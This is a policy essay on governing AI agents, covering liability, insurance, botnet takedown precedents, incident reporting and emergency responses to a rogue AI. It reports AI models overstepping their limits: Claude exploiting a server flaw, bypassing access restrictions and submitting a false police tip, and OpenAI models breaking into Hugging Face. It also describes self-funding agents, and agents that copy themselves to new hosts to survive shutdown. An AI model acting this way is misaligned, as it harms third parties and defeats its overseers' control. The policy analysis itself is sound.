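Identifiers are likely to cover agents from large companies much better than agents that people run themselves. Few drone owners added a Remote ID module to an older drone, while most kept the equipment built into new ones. OpenClaw users would probably do the same with agent identifiers, but a fraudster would remove any built-in identifier.

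A website could refuse all unlabelled agents, but it would first have to tell them apart from people. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from unlabelled agents. If its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it will turn away 18,000 agents and 9,800 people. The site could ask everyone it flags to prove that they are human, but the more reliable proofs tend to require personal information.

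### A false tip to the police

Identifiers could also help a website report a problem to the company responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have on real websites. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

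Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than security incidents it reported in July and September. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The Philadelphia police did identify themselves. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on the police's site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there saying it might have information about a case. The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

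*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Few operators are in a better position to notice, because Anthropic was testing its own model and could check its own records. It also chose to tell the police. If somebody had sent the same tip using K3 on a private server, the police would probably never have learned that an AI wrote it.

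Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*) and said it was changing Claude's training. Those steps apply only to Anthropic's own models and tests.

The police site's spam filter caught the tip without identifying who or what had sent it. An identifier would have let the police contact Anthropic in July, but only if somebody had looked through the spam. The police also can't protect the form by requiring a login, because some witnesses will come forward only if they can stay anonymous.

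## Insurers and liability law

A website that can't keep a harmful agent out may be able to make somebody pay for the damage. Liability law determines who owes the money, and a liability insurer agrees to pay it in return for a premium. The insurer loses money whenever a customer causes harm, so it has a reason to make customers more careful. Some scholars therefore think insurers could regulate AI faster and with better information than a government agency could.

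Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this carelessness.

### How an insurer regulates

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Careful customers pay less | Car insurers often took 20% off for a LoJack transmitter |
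| Conditions | The customer must take certain precautions | A company must add a second step to its logins |
| Inspection | The insurer's experts examine the risk | Engineers visit a landfill before the insurer covers it |
| Exclusion | The policy leaves out one kind of loss | A business policy no longer covers harm from generative AI |
| Refusal | The insurer won't sell, renew or pay | An engineer finds a boiler unsafe |

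Insurance and liability law work only if somebody is liable and has assets to lose. Weil and Arnold argued in their comments on a Californian AI policy report (2025) that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. Insurers also have to know which precautions work, and they have to be able to measure losses to tell which customers deserve a lower price.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue set out the optimistic view in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they argue that an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge a lower premium and win customers from its competitors. They also cite evidence that underground fuel tank accidents fell by more than 20% when Michigan closed its state insurance fund and tank owners had to buy private cover.

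Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such cases are unusual. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance itself creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists some of the sceptics' examples, including insurers that charged too little to gain market share and insurers that helped customers hide information from the courts. Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often.

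### Boilers

Boiler explosions killed 710 people in Britain in the 1860s, up from 209 in the 1840s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Some workers put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. In 1855 manufacturers in Manchester founded an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to keep the government from inspecting them. Its committee opposed insurance because of moral hazard, but after competitors began selling inspection and insurance together, the association had to offer its own financial guarantee.

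Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but in 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the country's total. Even perfect inspection would have left most boilers as dangerous as before. The firms that signed up were probably already the more careful ones. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept using such boilers, with disastrous results.

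By the mid-1880s deaths had fallen to about 30 a year, although there were many more boilers. Inspection may have helped, but so may stronger steel and better construction. Bartrip concludes that the private inspectors almost certainly delayed government regulation, so voluntary inspection may have led to some deaths while preventing others.

American boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, according to Fitch in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. From 1906 to 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous. Locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured and exploded often, but explosions fell soon after federal regulators began to control the boilers' design and inspection. Insurers and the state can evidently both provide good inspection, but only the state can force every owner to accept it.

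### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A firm can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment can't make a bankrupt firm pay. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and the firm responsible has $10 million in assets:

expected cost to society: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

expected cost to the firm: 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

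A safeguard that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk would save society $5 million a year but save the firm only $50,000. The firm would therefore have little financial reason to buy it.

Compulsory insurance could change that. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year, or $5 million with the safeguard, so the firm would gain by buying the safeguard. If it couldn't afford even the lower premium, it would have to stop, which is the right result when an activity is worth less than the harm it is likely to cause. Trout notes that the law must require this cover, since no firm wants to insure against debts it would never have to pay. He cites evidence from environmental law that such mandates can work.

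The United States has long required nuclear operators to carry insurance, while also capping their liability. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers were willing to cover only $60 million per reactor. Each site now carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor, so each owner has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. The two layers of cover total about $16 billion.

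By law, the operators don't have to pay for damage above the cap. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including cleanup and decommissioning, at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million. Federal inspectors also work at every American nuclear plant, so it's hard to tell how much the insurers have contributed to safety.

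Trout similarly proposes requiring a few large AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement, because the risk would stay with that developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the paper. His plan could make developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI more careful, but an American mandate couldn't easily bind Moonshot.

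### Cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would teach companies to protect their computers. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to strengthen security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security could still pay the same.

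Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of thorough technical inspections. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, even if some old accounts didn't have it turned on. Some insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident because the victims' lawyers could obtain them and use them against the insured company.

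A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised premiums sharply. Many also began to require multi-factor authentication, secure backups and intrusion detection software. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

There is little good evidence on whether insurance made companies safer. In 2021, researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped, but their study came too early to judge the stricter requirements. Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would be misleading, because companies with good security find it easier to get cover, just as careful mill owners probably found it easier to insure their boilers.

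CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives insurers more credit, arguing that their requirements largely determined companies' security practices. But it says insurers never developed a reliable way to verify what customers told them. Both accounts could be right if insurers spread a few useful precautions without carefully checking that customers had taken them. Cyber insurers also have a harder job than boiler insurers did, because criminals change their methods when companies improve their defences.

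### Insurers retreat from AI

Many business policies cover harm from AI because nobody thought to exclude it. In January 2026, ISO, which writes policy wording for much of the industry, made three standard exclusions for generative AI available to American insurers. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The other two each remove part of that cover.

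More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover, since an insurer can get approval for an exclusion without using it. Some insurers in Britain have instead begun to write AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

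Insurers have good reasons to be cautious, since they often can't see which models a customer uses or what safeguards it has. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so one fault could hurt them all at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If a fault in one shared model would cause all the losses at once, the average payout is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill.

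The effectiveness of precautions is also uncertain. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in the claim. If she is roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse the checklist they developed for ransomware.

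A few insurers offer cover specifically for AI. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and now insures its performance. But these specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, and Kenneally says most companies haven't bought one.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for agents that covers areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. Companies must pass an audit and technical tests to be certified. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's founders, compares the plan to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Like a boiler inspection, testing an agent examines the product itself, which a questionnaire does not. There is little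 public evidence so far on whether certified agents cause fewer losses, and an agent can behave differently after a model update.

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a small contractor whose clients demand proof of insurance, but not of the largest AI developers. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement with its own money. Exclusions will therefore probably do more to discourage cautious businesses from using AI than to discourage the companies that build the most powerful models.

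### Who is liable for AI

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume that a defect existed or that it caused the harm.

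The directive covers death, injury, and damage to personal property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who sent money to an AI-assisted scammer couldn't use it to recover that money from the model's developer.

It also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free add-on for agents would probably qualify, but a company that built it into a product would be liable if a defect in the add-on hurt someone. Moonshot gives K3's weights away, but a court might well refuse it the exemption because it also sells access to the model and restricts large hosts through its licence.

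A company that substantially modifies a model and supplies it can become liable as its manufacturer. This gives businesses a reason to keep a model's safeguards, but Gomes points out that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI claim compensation.

The draft US SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The rule seems to fit the Hugging Face breach well, because Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's models when they broke into its systems and so couldn't have protected itself by choosing a safer product. Trout thinks insurers can achieve the most with large accidents of this kind, because the victims aren't customers who can switch to another developer. One of his examples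 from 2025, a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, is close to what OpenAI's models did seven months later.

The draft would probably help much less when someone deliberately uses a model to commit a crime, since the model would be doing what its user wanted. California's existing law on frontier AI, SB 53, mainly requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) notes that it caps financial penalties. The reports could still give insurers some of the information they lack.

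Making developers liable doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. For harms too large to insure, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If a court imposed them after a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, the company would pay for the risk while it still had money.

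### A person with a model at home

| Who causes the harm | Who might have to pay | What an insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A business whose agent makes a mistake | The business, and perhaps its software supplier | Inspect the agent, set conditions or exclude AI |
| A developer whose model does something unintended | The developer, up to its assets and insurance | Test the model and price the risk |
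| A fraudster renting a model from a host | The fraudster, and perhaps the host if the law makes it liable | Require the host to check its customers |
| An anonymous person running a model at home | That person, if anyone can identify them | Help possible victims protect themselves |

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home escapes nearly all of these tools. No host has records of what they did, so a victim may not know whom to sue. Even if the victim finds the user, the user may have little money. Suppose somebody causes $1 million of harm, owns $20,000 and has a 5% chance of getting caught. The expected payment is 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but it also depends on the chance of getting caught.

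Trout writes that "Insurers will never replace the police." Someone who intends to cause harm has no reason to buy liability insurance, so a higher premium or a new exclusion doesn't affect them. Liability insurance also generally doesn't cover deliberate harm.

An insurer can still influence what potential victims do. A cyber insurer can require a hospital to keep offline backups, which help it recover regardless of who attacked it or which model they used. Small hospitals may benefit least, because those with the weakest security find it hardest to get cover. If the insurer turns them away, they get neither compensation nor a reason to improve.

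## Botnets and shutdowns that need many actors

An insurer, a bank or a cloud provider can withdraw only its own service, and even Parler, which lost several suppliers at once, was back online within weeks. Organisations that plan a shutdown together might achieve more. The closest precedent is the effort to shut down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by a remote operator. Like a downloaded model, a botnet's software runs on machines that don't belong to the people trying to stop it.

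### McColo

In 2008 McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers of several large spam botnets and did little about complaints. The two firms that connected McColo to the internet both cut it off on 11 November, after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. Six major botnets lost contact with the machines they controlled, according to Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009). At the British internet provider that Clayton studied, one filter had been rejecting up to 900,000 emails a day to addresses that didn't exist. That fell to about 50,000 a day after the shutdown.

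Spamhaus, which compiles lists of spam sources, saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. McColo briefly got back online through another network, and the bots resumed sending spam until that network dropped it a few hours later. Their return is good evidence that disconnecting McColo caused the fall in spam.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level, according to Google figures reported in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If the volume fell by 60% and then recovered steadily, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam, a large benefit from a decision by two companies. But nobody had cleaned the hijacked computers, so the operators only had to find new control servers.

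### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared the same month and spread among Windows computers that lacked a recent security patch. Every day, each infected machine checked 250 new web addresses for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250, because the worm's author could send instructions by registering any one of them.

Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009 to block the addresses used by the Conficker botnet. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with 15 members. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, agreed to waive its registration fees. This mattered because an earlier effort to block addresses used by Srizbi, another botnet, had lapsed over the cost. China's registry also joined quickly.

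The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under 116 endings, most of them national ones such as .de. The group had less than three weeks to enlist registries in over 100 countries. Most cooperated, but a few said their national rules didn't allow it, and some wanted a court order before blocking an address someone already owned. The group also mistakenly left two addresses unregistered in March, which let the author update more machines, and nearly a million computers ended up with the new version.

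The group could tolerate an occasional miss because each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day. On any one day, only about 1% of these machines would contact a single unblocked address, though updated machines could also pass instructions to one another. The malware's author used some of them to sell fake antivirus software but lost control of most of the botnet.

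Removing the worm went much worse. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed almost six years of connection records and found nearly a million machines still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on the rate of cleanup. Some providers may have thought a botnet without an operator wasn't worth cleaning up, but the infected machines were still vulnerable, and some were also part of a newer botnet, GameOver Zeus.

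### Emotet

Emotet started in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later sold other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to the computers it had infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries took over its servers in an operation that the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated.

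Infected machines then began contacting servers that the police controlled. German federal police used this connection to send them a file that removed Emotet on 25 April. The file didn't remove anything else that criminals had installed through Emotet.

Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, far below the earlier count of 1.6 million, although the two counts cover different periods. The cleanup forced Emotet's operators to rebuild almost from nothing, but enough of them were still free to do so.

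### Mozi

A botnet can also work without any control servers. Mozi infected home routers and video recorders, which passed commands and copies of the software directly to one another. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that removed Mozi from devices, and many people considered it finished. About two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,500 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in an earlier study of 2022. Nobody seems to maintain Mozi any more, but it survives by infecting devices whose owners never fixed old flaws.

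### What joint action needs

| Condition | McColo | Conficker | Emotet | AI agents that people run themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared dependency | Two network connections | Web addresses | Control servers | None that all of them need, though many share hosts, email services and banks |
| Trusted contacts | A newspaper and two firms | Researchers, registries and ICANN | Police forces | Few so far |
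| Authority to alter other people's machines | Not needed | Lacking | Used by German police | Unclear |
| A coordinator | None | A volunteer group | Europol and Eurojust | None |

Trust was critical in the response to the Conficker worm, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*. The response group began as a small mailing list whose members nearly all knew one another. It grew quickly and split into smaller teams in mid-March. By late March the main list had at least 300 subscribers, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading its messages.

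Legal authority made the biggest difference to cleanup. The Conficker group could block addresses but couldn't delete the worm from strangers' computers, whereas the police did delete Emotet. Deletion is a sensitive power because a faulty removal file could damage thousands of innocent people's machines. US officials stressed that foreign police, not FBI agents, had replaced the Emotet malware. American judges can authorise such operations, however, and since 2016 a single warrant has been able to cover hijacked computers in many districts. In April 2021 the FBI used a court order to delete intruders' files from hundreds of email servers without asking the owners first.

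### Agents that pay their own way

The AI agents hardest to shut down would be those that earn money, rent their own computers and move when they lose one. Hu and Rong list Spore.fun's agents among systems that run on "infrastructure no single party can terminate". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), their earlier study of Spore.fun, found that the agents depended on people much more than that phrase suggests.

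Each Spore.fun agent launched a cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to delete itself. The first agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 2025, only the first agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

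Trading bots interfered with the offspring from the start. They watched the parents' wallets and bought each new token the moment it appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers. The human developers had to redesign the launch procedure twice. Internet trolls repeated an insult until an agent stored it in memory and began using it. The social network X, where the agents looked for buyers, limited how often they could post and could suspend them for inauthentic behaviour. The developers also kept a kill switch that could shut down any agent.

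So Spore.fun doesn't show that agents can already survive without human help or against human opposition. But its agents used models from early 2025, and another developer could leave out the kill switch.

Cutting off an agent's income may also take a long time to work. At the earlier estimate of $1,700 a day for servers that can hold Kimi K3, an agent with $114,000 could run for about two months. An agent that needed only one data-centre chip, at $3 an hour, could run for more than four years if its cryptocurrency kept its value.

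Agents in a more recent experiment, *OpenLife* (2026), also struggled to earn money. Their mass posts drew little response, and they ran into blocks when they tried to get paid. They adapted by moving to platforms that suited them better and warning one another about a fraudulent job site. They also created a procedure to move an encrypted copy of an agent to another machine once the group agrees that the agent's host has gone down. If this works reliably, switching off one host will not stop the agent.

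An agent that runs out of money can also come back. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines agents that outlive their owners on a blockchain. An agent freezes when its wallet is empty, but anyone can revive it by sending money, even decades later. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the services around such agents, which they call "quarantine rather than culling". Websites would delist the agents, and issuers of digital currency would freeze their funds.

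Blockchain users once acted together to undo what a program did. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum, and diverted about $50 million. Most of the network adopted a changed ledger that returned the money. A minority refused and kept the original ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

### Where the comparison fails

The owner of a hijacked computer usually wants the malware gone, but somebody who runs OpenClaw wants to keep the agent. Police who deleted it would be acting against the owner's wishes and would need evidence about that particular agent. One removal file also worked on every Emotet infection because the police knew exactly what they were deleting, whereas OpenClaw agents differ in their models, settings and add-ons, and most are harmless.

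A botnet is also of little use to its operator once it loses contact, whereas an agent with its own model can keep following its last instructions. One uncooperative supplier does more damage to an AI shutdown than to a botnet shutdown. A registry that failed to block a Conficker address exposed a small share of the machines, but a host that keeps selling K3 after all the others stop can serve any customer who finds it, up to its chips' capacity.

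Some agents are easier to stop than a botnet because of the hardware they need. Mozi runs on home routers at their owners' expense, while an agent that uses K3 needs three expensive servers that somebody must pay for. Sealed hardware keeps a machine's owner from reading what an agent does, but the owner can still unplug the machine. A joint shutdown therefore looks feasible for agents that rely on the largest models, if investigators can find the hosts, but much less feasible for agents on home computers, where even unwanted software has survived for years.

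### Emergency options against a rogue AI

In the worst case, an AI system would escape human control, copy itself around the world and threaten humanity. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do about this alone and at short notice. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

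| Option | What it would take | Collateral cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Widespread damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield much of the equipment inside |
| Shutting down the internet | Control of most backbone networks, or of the 12 organisations that run the root of the naming system | Disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | A capable AI could find other routes |
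| Releasing another AI to starve or hunt the first | Tools that nobody has built | The second AI could also escape control | The rogue AI might defeat it |

If the internet's naming system were attacked, most lookups would keep working for about a day because computers keep copies of the records. An AI could also connect directly to numerical addresses without using names. The naming system looks like the easiest target for disrupting the internet because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States.

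An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet. The Conficker group worked through a mailing list, shared data and conference calls, so a similar group would lose some of its main tools during a shutdown.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are relatively more likely to work but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that existing options probably wouldn't be effective, so prevention matters most. He also recommends agreeing on a response with other countries in advance, since that could make local and regional measures practical. This seems his most useful conclusion, because the same preparations would help with lesser emergencies. For example, although no government would black out a continent to stop a fleet of fraudulent agents, several might well order data centres to disconnect them.

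### Who could coordinate now

Europol, national computer emergency teams and ICANN already have contacts and procedures from their work on botnets. They could use these against an AI agent that breaks into computers, whether or not an AI law covers it. The US and British AI testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, understand AI models better but can't order a host to shut anything down. No institution has the job of bringing together model developers, hosts, payment firms and police.

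*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same difficulty for lawful businesses. A company can control agents that work only inside its own systems, but once its agents deal with strangers' agents on the open internet, many of the necessary controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

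Coordinators would also have to find out who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. A government that mistook such agents for a foreign state's hackers could retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

### Duties to report incidents

Coordinators need early warning, but most existing duties to report AI incidents fall on developers.

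| Rule | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Usually 15 days | From December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general models with systemic risk | Developers | Without undue delay, with 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
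| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2 | Important organisations that suffer a serious incident | 24 hours | Through national laws, due in October 2024 |

The definitions leave large gaps. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground. The EU's voluntary code is closer to what a coordinator would need, because it gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including one where a model copies out its own weights.

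August (2026) points out in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that the EU's high-risk rules also miss incidents that cause no harm. August, who audits AI systems for a living, once found a university chatbot opening students' personal records that it didn't need. Engineers fixed the fault, but nobody had to record it. According to August, internal teams at OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of the Hugging Face breach. She wants fixed reporting deadlines and independent audits that cover testing as well as released products.

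Reporting every near miss could overwhelm the people who receive the reports. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. A workable rule might require immediate reports when a model gets into somebody else's systems or copies itself, and periodic summaries of other incidents.

The developers' duties help little with an agent on a private computer, because the developer can't see what the agent does and its owner has no duty to report. The first report would have to come from a victim. A European hospital, for example, must report a serious break-in within 24 hours, but it might never learn that an AI agent was behind it.
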